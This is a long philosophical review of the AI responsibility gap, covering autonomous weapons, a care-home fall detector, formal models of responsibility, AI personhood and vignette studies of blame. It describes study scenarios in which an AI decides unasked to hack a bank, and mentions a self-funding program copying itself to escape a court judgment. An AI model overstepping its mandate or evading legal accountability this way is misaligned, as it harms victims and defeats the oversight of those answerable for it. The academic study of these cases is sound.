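Himmelreich denies that autonomous weapons leave a responsibility gap, because he thinks commanders control whether the weapons cause harm. A commander decides whether, when and where to launch the weapon. More generally, Himmelreich thinks superiors can be responsible for what happens under their command even when they do not make every decision themselves.

Sven Nyholm reaches a similar conclusion by asking who supervises the machine. In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018), he treats a self-driving car as a limited kind of agent, working under people who set its goals and can stop it or update its software. He compares this to an adult and a child robbing a bank together, with the adult in charge. The child does some of the robbing, but we would blame the adult.

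Nyholm's comparison is a problem for Sparrow's analogy with child soldiers. If an officer sends ten-year-olds into a village with rifles, knowing he cannot control them, his lack of control seems, if anything, to make him more to blame for the killings. Sparrow could reply that the officer is to blame for sending the children, but not for each killing as if he had fired the shots himself. That may well affect how much blame he deserves, but he still did something seriously wrong by choosing to use fighters he could not control.

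Sparrow's argument depends on a weapon that makes enough of its own choices to excuse the officer who sent it, but not enough to be blamed itself. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* contends that his argument rests on an incoherent assumption. The middle position may be coherent, since children seem to occupy it, but it is much less clear why a machine in that position would excuse the officer.

In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke replies to Sparrow by pointing to the chain of command. Armies already distribute responsibility among people of different ranks, so we don't need to find one officer who controlled everything. The general who approved the weapon and the officer who chose the mission can each be responsible for their own part.

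Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that someone could agree in advance to take responsibility for whatever the machine does, in exchange for the prestige of a high office. Punishing the office-holder would then be less unfair, provided they had been free to refuse the post. The arrangement would make the office-holder answerable for the killings, but offering to take blame does not make a person deserve it.

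The appeal to supervision also has limits, because it supports blaming a supervisor only if the supervisor could have intervened. The care home's night nurse could not have, so we have to go back to an earlier decision to find anyone who had control. Whoever made that decision had less idea of what would happen.

### Knowledge

Matthias anticipates the reply that developers know their machines will sometimes fail. They may know, for example, that 97% of lifts operate within 1% of their best performance. He answers in a footnote that a statistic is not a guarantee against errors, so it does not help settle who is responsible.

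The argument that no one is to blame is too quick, because people can be responsible for harm whose details they could not foresee. An officer who orders an artillery barrage does not know which shell will go astray, but Sparrow still holds the officer responsible for the people it kills. A drunk driver knows only that drunk drivers sometimes hit people, but we do not excuse him when he hits a cyclist he had no way of foreseeing.

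Suppose the care home's manager knew that the detector missed 2% of falls. Over 200 falls, the manager should have expected about four misses. If the misses were independent, the probability of having none was 0.98 to the power of 200, or a little under 2%. A manager who had worked this out could hardly claim to be surprised that the detector missed a fall and a resident lay on the floor until breakfast.

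But this does not mean the manager is to blame, because the risk may have been reasonable. In that case, the manager had plenty of knowledge but did nothing wrong.

Knowing exactly how a machine might fail matters when that knowledge would have made a particular precaution possible. A manager who knows only the 2% figure has no reason to treat the resident with the unusual frame differently. If the developer had said that it had never tested the detector with such frames, the home could have kept the rounds for that one resident. Ignorance of the exact failure is therefore a good excuse for not taking that precaution, but a poor one for not taking a general precaution, such as a single round at three in the morning, which would have caught many kinds of failure. It is harder to say how general a warning has to be before people should act on it, and the question has come up again over the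 break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

Matthias's strongest cases involve machines so new that nobody has measured their failure rate. For example, no one had counted how often robot dogs that learn to gallop run into children. But parents and manufacturers can know that the rate is unknown, and we can assess their choice to let such a machine loose near a child as we would any other choice. Matthias partly concedes this in another footnote, where he says that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings. He calls this "a different point", but his critics consider it the main one.

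### Many hands

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that bureaucracies and companies were producing culpability gaps long before machines could learn. In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson named one source of these gaps the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it is difficult to say who is responsible.

The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in March 1987, and nearly 200 people died. The crew member who should have closed the doors had gone to sleep, nobody checked that they were closed, and the ship was unstable to begin with. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* cites the disaster as an example of many hands without a responsibility gap, because several people were to blame and it was only hard to work out how much blame each deserved. But Da Silva reports that the philosopher Philip Pettit uses the same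 disaster as an example of a gap, because the courts did not find any individual seriously enough at fault. Much of this disagreement is about whether one person to blame is enough to close the gap. If the blame has to be in proportion to nearly 200 deaths, a large gap remains.

A gap can also arise without anyone being careless. Da Silva describes a committee of three that will cut pay to fund safety measures only if a majority answers yes to each of three questions. If each member answers no to a different question, every question passes by two votes to one and the pay cut goes ahead, although each member's own answers imply that it should not. An angry employee who questioned all three members would find that each had, in effect, opposed the cut.

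Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that the responsibility gap in AI reduces to problems like these. The conference summary, *Uncovering the Gap* (Llorca Albareda, 2024), gives the steps most clearly. If an AI system is a moral agent that can bear responsibility, we should treat it and the people around it as a collective agent, as we sometimes treat a company. If it cannot bear responsibility, even if it is a moral agent of some lesser kind, the problem is again one of many hands. AI is still new in some respects, since people can now be responsible for the contents of huge databases and for the criteria used in training, and AI systems affect far more of life than most technologies do.

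This reduction works well for the care home, where the developer's choice of recordings combined with the manager's choice to end the rounds. It works less well for an inventor who builds a robot dog alone and takes every reasonable precaution, but whose dog runs into a neighbour's child. Only one person was involved, so if nobody is to blame, that is because it was an accident, like the loss of the vehicle on Mars. Accidents are also an old problem, so Llorca Albareda may be right that the gap is old even if the problem of many hands cannot explain all of it.

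### A gap in a two-step decision

Some researchers define responsibility gaps formally so that they can check in advance whether a decision procedure allows them. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, consider procedures in which each party acts once, in a fixed order, knowing what the earlier parties did. Under their definition, a party is responsible for a bad outcome if it had an option that would have prevented it, whatever the later parties did. There is a gap when the bad outcome happens and no party had such an option. They base this test on the principle that people are responsible only if they could have done otherwise. They credit the principle to Harry Frankfurt, but he stated it in order to reject it, using the example of Jones and Black.

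One of their examples is clemency for an innocent prisoner on death row. In many American states, the prisoner lives only if the clemency board supports the petition and the governor then grants it.

| Board | Governor | Result | Who could have guaranteed that the prisoner lived? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports | Grants | Lives | |
| Supports | Refuses | Executed | The governor |
| Refuses | Either | Executed | Nobody |

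If the board refuses, the governor cannot overrule it. The board could not have guaranteed the prisoner's life either, because the governor might have refused a petition the board supported. Let *b* and *g* stand for the board and the governor saying yes. The board would need $\exists b\,\forall g\,(b \wedge g)$, meaning a choice of *b* that saves the prisoner whatever *g* is, and no such choice exists. The governor needs only $\exists g\,(b \wedge g)$, which is true when the board has said yes and false when it has not. So if the board refuses and the innocent prisoner dies, nobody is responsible by this test.

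This seems to let the board off too lightly. In *Higher-Order Responsibility*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) offer a way to criticise it using second-order responsibility, which a party has if it could have guaranteed that there would be no gap. The board has second-order responsibility for the execution because, had it supported the petition, either the prisoner would have lived or the governor would have been responsible for the death. Jiang and Naumov prove that whenever the bad outcome happens in a procedure of this kind with *n* parties, somebody is responsible for it at order *n* or lower.

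But the results can be odd. In another example, three factories on a river each hold 20 kg of a pollutant, and 15 kg is enough to kill the fish. The first factory dumps its pollutant. By the basic test, it is not responsible for the dead fish, because it could not have stopped the other two from dumping theirs. It has only third-order responsibility, although its pollutant alone was more than enough to kill the fish.

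The problem with the test is that it requires a guarantee that a harm will not happen, which hardly anyone can give with AI systems. More testing would have made the missed fall less likely without ruling it out, so by this standard almost any accident could count as a gap. Jiang and Naumov mention other researchers who ask instead whether people failed to take the most effective step available to them, which is a better question to ask about the care home.

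The answer also depends on which decisions the model includes. Naumov's uncle once braked at a yellow light, and a lorry ran into the back of his car. In the model, the uncle is responsible because driving on would have avoided the crash, while the lorry driver is not, because the lorry was too heavy to stop in time. If we add the driver's earlier decision about how closely to follow, the driver is responsible too. Similarly, a model of the care home that starts with the resident's fall may include nobody who could have helped, but one that starts with the purchase of the detector will include several people who could have.

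### How much of the argument is left?

Some philosophers accept that responsibility gaps occur but deny that they matter much. Peter Königs (2022) asks those who worry about gaps to say more precisely when they occur, and argues that neither the gaps' consequences nor the rules of just war give good reason for concern. Champagne calls this position "Königs' compromise" and doubts that it is tenable. Huzeyfe Demirtas (2025) similarly holds that gaps are not new, that they are inevitable, and that they are no reason to avoid AI. Kasar (2025) holds that AI does create a problem about responsibility, but that the problem is not a gap.

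Sparrow's claim about just war is the hardest for Königs and Demirtas to dismiss. Suppose an autonomous aircraft bombs surrendering soldiers less often than human pilots do, like the more accurate machine in Danaher's comparison. The relatives of the dead can blame a pilot, but they may have no one to blame when the aircraft does it, and that is a real loss. But an officer who chose the aircraft because it would kill fewer surrendering soldiers has hardly treated them like vermin. Sparrow's point is much stronger against an army that chose the aircraft so that nobody could face trial, though in that case the people who made the choice are to blame.

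The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that no developer or user had enough control and knowledge to be blamed. That claim is false in many of the cases that worry people, because someone decided to use the machine while knowing roughly how it might fail. If the decision was unreasonable, that person is to blame. If it was reasonable, we can fairly call the harm an accident, and it is no longer obvious that anyone ought to be to blame. A human nurse who saw a resident on the floor and walked away would deserve blame because walking away would show indifference to the resident, but the detector's failure to send an alert doesn't show indifference.

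The argument is most defensible in Da Silva's version, which defines a gap as a shortage of blame. Perhaps the developer should have included a few more walking frames in the recordings, and the manager should have read the list of untested equipment. These are small faults that most people commit at work from time to time. Together they left someone lying on the floor all night with a broken hip, and blaming each person only for their own small fault leaves most of that harm unaccounted for.

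Such shortages can also suit a company, which can split a risky decision among enough departments and contractors that nobody's share of the blame is ever large. Jiang and Naumov's second-order responsibility is useful here because it draws attention to whoever could have set things up differently. Matthias's emphasis has moved in a similar direction, and by 2023, according to The Irish Times, he thought that closing the gap meant tackling companies like Google and Apple.

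## Responsibility without fault

The family of the resident with the broken hip may accept that everyone took reasonable care and still expect somebody from the home to visit the hospital, explain what happened and say sorry. They would rightly be upset if nobody came. Several philosophers have based accounts of responsibility on expectations like these, which do not depend on anyone having done wrong.

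### The lorry driver

Duff held that people must answer even for innocent accidents. Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, turns this idea into a condition that we can apply to AI. A person is answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and already had an obligation to guard against that type of harm, whether or not they met the obligation. Kiener calls this strict moral answerability.

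The main example, borrowed from Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who kills a child through sheer bad luck. He is answerable because he caused the death and because anyone who drives has an obligation to guard against hitting people. He owes the parents an answer even if they already know he was driving carefully. It can be short, perhaps only that he did his best and failed.

Other philosophers who write about answerability tend to disagree. David Shoemaker thinks people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, and the driver never judged it acceptable to hit anyone. Kiener's argument that the driver is answerable starts from John Gardner's point that a reason still applies after someone fails to act on it. A parent who could not take the children to the beach today has a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise, even if staying at home was justified. The driver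 had a reason to keep the child safe. He can no longer do that, and the next best thing includes facing the parents. Telling them it was bad luck and nothing to do with him would add disrespect to their loss. Kiener offers this as the best explanation of such cases and does not claim to have proved it.

In the care home, the developer's engineers chose the recordings and the manager ended the rounds. Both choices contributed to the resident's night on the floor, and the people who made them were obliged to guard against missed falls, so they are answerable however careful they were. The nurse is a harder case, because the nurse's only part was not walking the corridor, and Kiener sets aside the difficulties about responsibility for omissions. This leaves an awkward gap, since a machine that watches over people does most of its harm by failing to act.

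### Too many people to ask

Many people meet Kiener's condition. In one of his examples, Carol writes software that speeds up a self-driving car when the road looks clear, but the software occasionally mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the car's owner, fits tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused this. Kiener thinks Carol and Dan are each answerable for the whole crash. Following Michael Zimmerman, he denies that each person's responsibility shrinks when more people share it. If testers, interface designers and safety consultants also contributed, they are answerable too.

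Someone whose mistake played no part in an injury is not answerable for it. Suppose the nurse's phone also had a flat battery that night. An alert would not have got through, but the detector never sent one, so whoever forgot to charge the phone is presumably not answerable.

Kiener concludes that AI produces an abundance of responsibility where others see a gap, and that this creates a dilemma. Too many people are answerable to hold all of them to account in practice, but picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. He suggests that one of them volunteer. The usual objection to such proposals, including Champagne and Tonkens's office-holder, is that nobody can create responsibility just by declaring it. On Kiener's account, though, the volunteer was already answerable, and coming forward gives others permission to question them in particular. If the home's director went to see the family,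 the family could press the director for answers without treating anyone unfairly.

The dilemma may be milder than Kiener suggests. He says that people who contributed more can have a stronger obligation to answer, and that it may be appropriate to approach them first. That gives the family a principled reason to start with the manager and leave the developer's third tester alone. But contributions are hard to measure. Kiener concedes that even the comparison between causing a harm alone and causing it jointly depends on which theory of causation one accepts.

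Someone who believes in responsibility gaps will object that the relatives of soldiers whom an autonomous aircraft bombed as they surrendered may want somebody to blame, not an explanation. Kiener replies that once people have a fair and workable system for answering to each other, they have no further need for blame, unless the answers reveal that someone was at fault. But his own dilemma implies that we lack such a system, so his reply doesn't yet answer the objection.

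### Parents and programmers

At a family dinner in a restaurant, a child angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap. We expect the child's parents to apologise, check that the cousin is unhurt and help clean up. The people at the next table have no such duty. If the parents only told the child off, as a stranger might, they would seem not to understand what being a parent involves.

In *Mind the Gap*, Goetze (2022) uses this example to argue that people can be responsible for what another person or thing does without being to blame for it. Goetze calls this vicarious responsibility and explains it by "moral entanglement", a special connection between one's own agency and the other's behaviour. Programmers have this connection with the systems they build, so when a system does harm they could not have predicted, they are obliged to take responsibility even though they do not deserve blame.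 In the care home's case, the developer's engineers should contact the family, find out why the model missed the fall and warn other homes about the walking frame.

Goetze thinks making developers pay regardless of fault might be good policy but would solve the wrong problem, because a court order to pay does not settle what the engineers morally owe. It also cannot explain why they may take credit when the system works, as Goetze thinks they may. Goetze objects that engineers can exploit the present uncertainty by accepting praise and deflecting calls to put things right. The fall detector's engineers could be proud of its two good years, but they could then hardly deny any responsibility for the bad night.

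The comparison with parents is strained in one respect, because parents live with a child for years, whereas an engineer may have labelled recordings for three months and then changed jobs. Goetze acknowledges that programmers are often far back in the causal chain and that large teams dilute each member's part. But the parents' duty to apologise never depended on their controlling the gravy, so Goetze can say that an engineer's lack of control does not remove the duty either. This does not address the engineer's lack of closeness to the detector. The home chose the detector and relied on it every night for two years, so it seems more like the parent than a departed engineer does.

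### Following the decision to delegate

*Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (Porter, 2021) also uses the example of a care home. The manager, David, has brought in robots that help residents stand up from their chairs. Specialists in ageing and physical therapy helped develop the robots, which adapt their pressure and speed to each person. One day, a resident called Tom expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside. For no discernible reason, this combination makes the robot pull too hard, and it wrenches his shoulders and wrists.

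Following T. M. Scanlon, Porter separates the question of whom we can attribute the injury to from the question of whether that person deserves blame. She attributes it to the people who decided to delegate the task, even though they neither controlled the robot afterwards nor foresaw what it would do. These include David, who put the robot to work, and the people who designed it, set its limits and approved it.

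Under Porter's standard, they deserve blame not only if they were negligent, but also if they left moral values out of their assessment of the risk or if their purpose did not justify imposing it. David seems to meet this standard, because the robots help residents and spare the staff exhausting work. In the home with the fall detector, we can attribute the injury to the manager and the developer but not to the nurse, who delegated nothing. How much blame the manager deserves depends on why the rounds ended. A manager who wanted residents to get help faster has a good defence, but one who wanted to save a salary and never considered what the residents might lose is to blame.

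This may look like dropping the requirements of control and knowledge wherever they are inconvenient. In another of Porter's cases, Jacinta is riding to the supermarket in a self-driving car when a child runs out from behind parked cars. Shadows from the trees delay the car's sensors, and the car prompts her to take over too late for her to act. By Porter's principle, the child's injury is partly attributable to Jacinta, who only let the car drive. Porter can answer that attribution makes Jacinta properly subject to moral assessment, which may clear her. But then attributing the injury to her means little more than that she owes the child's mother an answer, which Kiener would also say.

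Porter thinks delegation is relevant to the moral justification of vicarious liability, the legal rule that makes an employer pay for wrongs its employees commit at work, even if it hired and supervised them carefully. The employer chose to act through somebody else, and it would be strange if that choice reduced what it owed to the people affected. The rule normally applies only if an employee did something wrong, so the resident faces the same obstacle as with the non-delegable duty in the swimming case.

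The moral argument does not have this limit, because it depends on the decision to delegate, not on the conduct of whoever received the task. The resident's injury is the same whether a watchman dozes or a sensor misses the fall, and so is the home's benefit from delegating the watch. If the argument is sound, the home owes the resident as much in either case, even though only the watchman can be at fault.

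### The company as a wrongdoer

Some of the responsibility may belong to an organisation and not to anyone in it. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a company is an agent in its own right, which acts on something like beliefs and goals. Economists explain what firms do by treating them as agents, and List thinks this gives us reason to accept that they are, much as we accept that gravity is real because it is indispensable to physics.

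A company's acts are not automatically the acts of its members. In List's view, members are responsible for what the company does only if they knowingly and willingly carried it out, authorised it or designed the organisation. When their responsibility doesn't account for all the harm, as List and Pettit think happened in the *Herald of Free Enterprise* ferry disaster, courts could hold the company itself responsible for its sloppy procedures and target its assets or its permission to operate. *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, from the Institute for Ethics in AI, describes a similar view, that the British state and the NHS are both to blame for knowingly giving patients contaminated products and covering it up.

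List's account is a good answer to the problem of small faults that add up to a great harm. One manager's failure to read the list of untested equipment may be a minor lapse, but a company that runs forty bedrooms without making sure anybody reads such lists has failed much more seriously. The developer may likewise have had no procedure for finding out what equipment residents use. On List's account, the family can blame the home and the developer for these failings without exaggerating what any employee did.

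Whether companies can deserve blame is still in dispute. Piovarchy (2023), in *Attributionist Group Agent Responsibility*, treats this as a separate question from whether companies are agents with duties. A company cannot feel guilt, and by Sparrow's test it could no more be punished than a robot could. But it has people in it who understand moral reasons and can bring them into its decisions. Unlike the detector, the home's board can read the family's complaint, see that it is just and bring back the rounds.

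That difference also weakens List's comparison between companies and AI systems. In *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, Bhargava and Velasquez (2019) argue that companies and AI systems differ too much for one to be a model for the other.

List argues that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers have built them to function as moral agents or somebody has agreed to take over the liability. Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, objects that requiring moral agency is too onerous, because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check a system's quality. He adds that agreements to transfer liability work only by applying rules about group responsibility that we can justify without mentioning AI. The care home example supports his second point, since a contract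 could state whether the home or the developer pays for missed falls without anyone having to decide whether the detector is an agent.

### Suing the machine

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, by Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society grants when doing so is useful. It proposes that we stop asking whether an AI system really is a person. A society can split the bundle, for example by letting people sue a system that has no right to vote.

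Leibo and colleagues' main example is a program that earns enough money to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner dies, and then causes harm. There is no owner to sue, and the code may have come from volunteers all over the world. The paper compares the program to a ship. Under maritime law, a court can arrest a ship and, if its owners do not appear, sell it to pay the claim. A court could similarly seize the program's money or shut it down. Leibo and colleagues doubt that requiring every system to have a human sponsor would be enough, because sponsors can die, hide behind shell companies or argue that they could not have foreseen what the system would do.

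A program might escape such a judgment by copying itself under a new name. Leibo and colleagues therefore suggest a register of systems that records which system created which. They also propose a "digital peculium", named after the fund that a Roman slave owner could set aside for a slave to do business with. The system would have to hold capital or carry insurance to cover the damage it might do.

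The family in the care home doesn't need to sue the detector, because they can find the home and the developer. A fund attached to the detector could still be useful if it paid the resident quickly. But the Roman fund also capped what the owner had to pay, and a similar cap would let the developer avoid paying the full cost of an injury. If the developer put £20,000 into each detector's fund, and liability were capped at that amount, a resident whose injury cost £60,000 would have to cover the other £40,000.

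Leibo and colleagues can reply that personhood is mainly for systems whose owners nobody can trace, and that courts could still pursue an operator where there is one. They also assume that the companies supplying the underlying models are already accountable, but much of the debate is about whether they are. It would be safer to hold the owner liable for whatever the fund does not cover.

Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, reject the usual reading of the cases about ships. Naming an object as the defendant lets a court reach owners who are absent or unknown. In the 1828 American case *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine*, for example, nobody thought the casks were responsible. Alexander and colleagues think the law should keep treating current AI systems as objects and holding people or companies responsible for the harm these systems cause.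 They are open to recognising some far more humanlike future systems as persons in the way that human beings are, but think corporate personhood would be a poor fit. If they are right about the ships, maritime law is a precedent for reaching a machine's owner, but only a weak precedent for holding the machine responsible in the owner's place.

### Is blame worth protecting?

Much of the worry about machines that nobody can blame assumes that blame does some good. Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, doubts this. In Gogoshin's account, the two main purposes of holding people responsible are to improve their behavior and to get harm repaired. Blame often fails to improve behavior because people learn to avoid blame instead of harm. It often fails to get harm repaired because many wrongdoers cannot repair what they have done, and an apology made under pressure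 may not show real remorse.

Gogoshin takes an example from the philosopher Bruce Waller. Toyota once fired assembly-line workers for their mistakes, so workers hid small problems until they became big ones, and the cars were bad. The company then began to value reports of problems and look for their causes in the manufacturing process, and it became known for quality. Waller says that errors in air traffic control also fell sharply after a similar change. Other things may have changed too in both cases, but it is plausible that blame discourages reporting. A nurse who expects to be blamed for a missed fall is unlikely to mention near misses from the month before.

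Gogoshin would replace blame with more control beforehand. The people with a stake in a system should know what it does and how often it fails, and should agree to its use. Their agreement should depend on whether the system is needed and serves the public interest. So the residents and their families should have seen the detector's error rate and had a say before the home ended the rounds. After the fall, the home should look for what went wrong in its procedures rather than for someone to blame.

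The obvious objection is that the threat of blame also deters people. Gogoshin replies that other methods can achieve the purpose of deterrence, and that blame has no effect on an AI system anyway. The second point does not answer the objection, because the people who need deterring are those who might sell or install a detector without proper tests. Gogoshin recognises that negligent companies may release systems too early, but relies on the stakeholders to stop them, and a company can evade them by hiding its error rate. The Toyota example also supports a narrower conclusion than Gogoshin draws. Toyota stopped punishing workers for honest mistakes but remained responsible for its cars. Similarly, a care home could stop punishing its nurses for honest mistakes and still owe the family an explanation.

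### Where the accounts conflict

Kiener, Porter and List all give reasons to hold the home responsible in some sense, even if it chose the detector carefully. Leibo and colleagues would also start with the home, because it owns the detector. On Gogoshin's view, the home should have been given duties to the residents before it ended the rounds. Goetze writes about computing professionals, so his argument applies to the home only if we extend the comparison with parents.

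Kiener, Goetze, Porter and List also agree that the developer's side bears some responsibility, but they disagree about who bears it. Goetze has individual engineers in mind, while List would often hold the company responsible. Kiener would say that a junior tester who ran routine checks on the detector is answerable for the broken hip, because the tester contributed to it and had a duty to guard against it. List would probably say that the tester is not responsible for what the company did, because the tester neither authorised nor designed anything.

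Porter would blame the manager who ended the rounds to save a salary, while Gogoshin would have the home stop blaming people, so they cannot both be right. A capped fund for the detector is also incompatible with the moral case for vicarious liability, which holds that the home must answer for the tasks it delegates. The home would then owe the resident the £40,000 left after the fund pays its £20,000, but under the cap nobody owes it.

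## Experiments on blame and on delegating to machines

Most of the philosophers discussed so far would not blame the night nurse, who had no control over the fall detector. The resident's family, a jury or the home's owners might blame the nurse anyway. Over the past decade, psychologists have studied whom people blame when a human and a machine both contribute to some harm. They usually give different versions of a short story, called a vignette, to randomly chosen groups and compare the groups' ratings.

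These ratings measure whom people blame, and people can be wrong about who is blameworthy. The ratings are still useful because people act on the blame they expect. A nurse who expects to be blamed for a machine's failures will work differently, and so will a company that expects to escape blame. Other experiments study behaviour directly by giving people a chance to hand a task to a machine.

### Two drivers and a pedestrian

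In May 2016, a man died when his Tesla hit a lorry while Autopilot was on. Rumours soon spread that he had been watching a Harry Potter film, but investigators found no evidence of it. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked whether people generally blame the human more when both human and machine fail.

Participants read stories about a car with two drivers. The primary driver steers, and the secondary driver watches and takes over if the primary driver makes a mistake. Either can be a person or a machine. In one story, a pedestrian is walking in the car's lane. The primary driver keeps going, the secondary driver does nothing, and the pedestrian dies, although swerving would have hurt nobody. In another, the primary driver is safely on course when the secondary driver swerves and kills a pedestrian in the next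 lane. Participants rate from 0 to 100 how blameworthy each driver is and how much each caused the death. When a driver is a machine, some participants rate the car and others rate the company that made it.

When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver far more than the other, and whether the driver was a person or a machine made no reliable difference. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the person more than the machine. The gap was about 17 points in each of the first two studies, which recruited 786 and 779 Americans through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks.

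An earlier version of the paper, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), gives the averages behind this gap. A person who failed to correct a machine scored 73, and a person who failed to correct another person scored 74. The steering machine scored 57 if its supervisor was a person, but 68 if its supervisor was another machine. So the machine received less blame because a person was there, but the person received no extra blame. When the person steered and the machine supervised, the person's score rose only from 74 to 78, while the machine's fell from 69 to 53.

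Awad and colleagues then rewrote the story as a realistic newspaper article. The gap was 11 points among 375 people from Mechanical Turk, but only 2.6 points among 2,000 people chosen to represent the American population. Both groups read the same articles and answered the same questions, so the size of the effect seems to depend heavily on who is answering, though its direction was the same in 33 of the 40 demographic subgroups the researchers compared.

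Awad and colleagues worry that juries will be too lenient with carmakers, and suggest that national safety rules may be needed. A gap of 2.6 points is weak support for this. Jurors also hear experts and argue with each other for days, while the study's participants read a few paragraphs about fictional people.

### Sharing a loan desk with an AI

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 1,801 participants, in which people tended to hold the human responsible rather than blame an AI colleague, even when blaming the AI could have protected them.

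In the first study, participants imagined working at a bank, approving loans with a teammate. The teammate was a human colleague for half of them and an AI system for the other half. They then learned that customers had complained of discrimination and that an audit had found their team responsible. They were not told what they or their teammate had done wrong. Participants used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate their own share of the responsibility. The average was 41 for those with a human teammate and 48 for those with an AI.

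The gap was larger in the later studies, at about 9 to 13 points. It appeared whether participants judged themselves or an employee called Jo, although they judged themselves less harshly. It was about the same size whether the team had falsified clients' finances or only put the wrong numbers on some files.

Nyilasy and colleagues think the explanation is perceived autonomy, meaning how independently each teammate seems able to act. People may see an AI as doing what its instructions allow, which leaves the human as the one who could have questioned the decision. In the second study, 602 participants also used sliders to divide autonomy between the teammates. The human got about 70 points when the teammate was an AI and 53 when it was another person. Having an AI teammate raised the human's share of responsibility by 12 points. In a statistical analysis, perceived autonomy accounted for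 about 5 of these points, leaving about 7 unexplained.

They also tested two rival explanations. One was that working with an AI threatens people's sense of their own worth, so they claim responsibility to feel important. The other was that people think an AI has less of a mind than a human does. Participants did think this, but how much mind they saw in the teammate did not predict how they divided responsibility.

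This is suggestive evidence that autonomy affects blame, but the method favoured autonomy over the teammate's mind as the explanation. Participants divided autonomy with the same kind of slider they had just used to divide responsibility, so they may have made the two answers match. They rated the teammate's mind on a separate seven-point scale, which made a match less likely. The researchers also did not preregister the studies, which would have meant publishing their analysis plans beforehand. A better test would vary the AI's autonomy in the story and measure whether blame changes.

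### The AI that hacked a bank

Carro and Lagnado (2026) ran this kind of test in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*. In their stories, an AI hacks hundreds of accounts at the fictional Zonda National Bank after talking to a user called Henry Brown. In the low-agency version, Henry tells it to make money by breaking into the bank. In the medium-agency version, he asks it only to "generate money quickly", and it decides on its own to hack the bank. In the high-agency version, he only mentions that he needs money for a political campaign. The AI infers that money would bring it influence and hacks the bank without being asked.

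About 160 British and American participants each read one version and rated how much blame Henry and the AI each deserved, from 0 to 100. When Henry ordered the crime, he averaged 87 and the AI 47. When he made the vague request, his average fell to 50 and the AI's rose to 74. This fits the idea that people blame whoever seems to have chosen the harmful act. But the high version, which gave the AI still more autonomy, produced almost the same ratings as the medium one.

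Henry scored 49 for talking about his campaign, which is odd, but people seem reluctant to give anyone a zero on these scales. Participants in the driving studies also gave some blame to passengers in fully automated cars and to the makers of ordinary cars driven by careless humans. Comparing the ratings with each other is safer than treating 49 as a measure of how guilty Henry seemed.

Another 160 participants read stories with the roles reversed. When the AI ordered Henry to hack the bank and he did, participants blamed him more than the AI, 87 to 57. When the AI vaguely told him to make money and he chose hacking, he scored 94 and the AI 26. Henry had scored 50 when he gave the AI the same vague instruction. So people judge a human more harshly than an AI for the same act, but they don't blame Henry more than the AI when the AI alone chose the crime.

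Carro and Lagnado then added the developer. In the low-agency version, the developer had found in testing that the AI could suggest ways to attack banks, but released it anyway to beat its competitors. Henry's rating was 88, the developer's 78 and the AI's 49. In the medium version, the developer had skipped proper security tests, and Henry went grocery shopping while the AI worked. Henry's ratings were lower than in the story without a developer, even though leaving the AI unsupervised should have made him look worse. The AI's ratings hardly changed.

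Participants also blamed him less when the story described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. After the vague request, his blame score was 28 instead of 50, though he had done the same thing. The groups were recruited in separate rounds, so they may have differed in other ways. If the result holds up, a company could make a customer or employee look less responsible just by describing its system in more detail.

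Carro and Lagnado say their results count against the responsibility gap, because people still hold humans responsible when an AI acts by itself. But Matthias and Sparrow argued that nobody would deserve the blame, and a survey cannot refute that. The high ratings for the AI seem closer to Danaher's retribution gap, though some participants may not have meant moral blame. As Awad and colleagues point out, we can say that a forest fire is to blame for driving people from their homes without wanting to punish it.

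### Why the results conflict

These studies seem to disagree about whether people blame the human or the machine more. The table compares the main cases. In the driving and hacking stories, participants rated each party separately, and the driving scores combine ratings of blame and of causing the death. In the loan story, participants divided 100 points of responsibility between the human and the machine.

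| Story | What the human did | What the machine did | Human's score | Machine's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car with a human supervisor (Awad and colleagues) | Failed to take over | Failed to swerve | 73 | 57 |
| Loan team, judged by an observer (Nyilasy and colleagues) | Not stated | Not stated | 65 | 35 |
| Bank hack after an explicit order (Carro and Lagnado) | Ordered the crime | Carried it out | 87 | 47 |
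| Bank hack after a vague request (Carro and Lagnado) | Asked for money | Chose the crime | 50 | 74 |

People judge the machine more harshly than the human only in the last story, where it alone does something clearly wrong. In the other three, the human also did wrong or might have. People seem to look first for whoever broke a rule, and tend to blame the human when that does not settle the matter. The wording may also influence them, since the vague-request story stresses that the AI "took the initiative" and made its decision "autonomously", which strongly suggests that the AI is to blame.

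The rating scale also affects what a study can show. In the loan study by Nyilasy and colleagues, participants used a slider on which blaming the AI less automatically meant blaming the human more. The driving studies used separate ratings, so participants could blame the machine less without blaming anyone else more. With separate ratings, the loan study might have found only that people blamed the AI less, not that they held the human more responsible.

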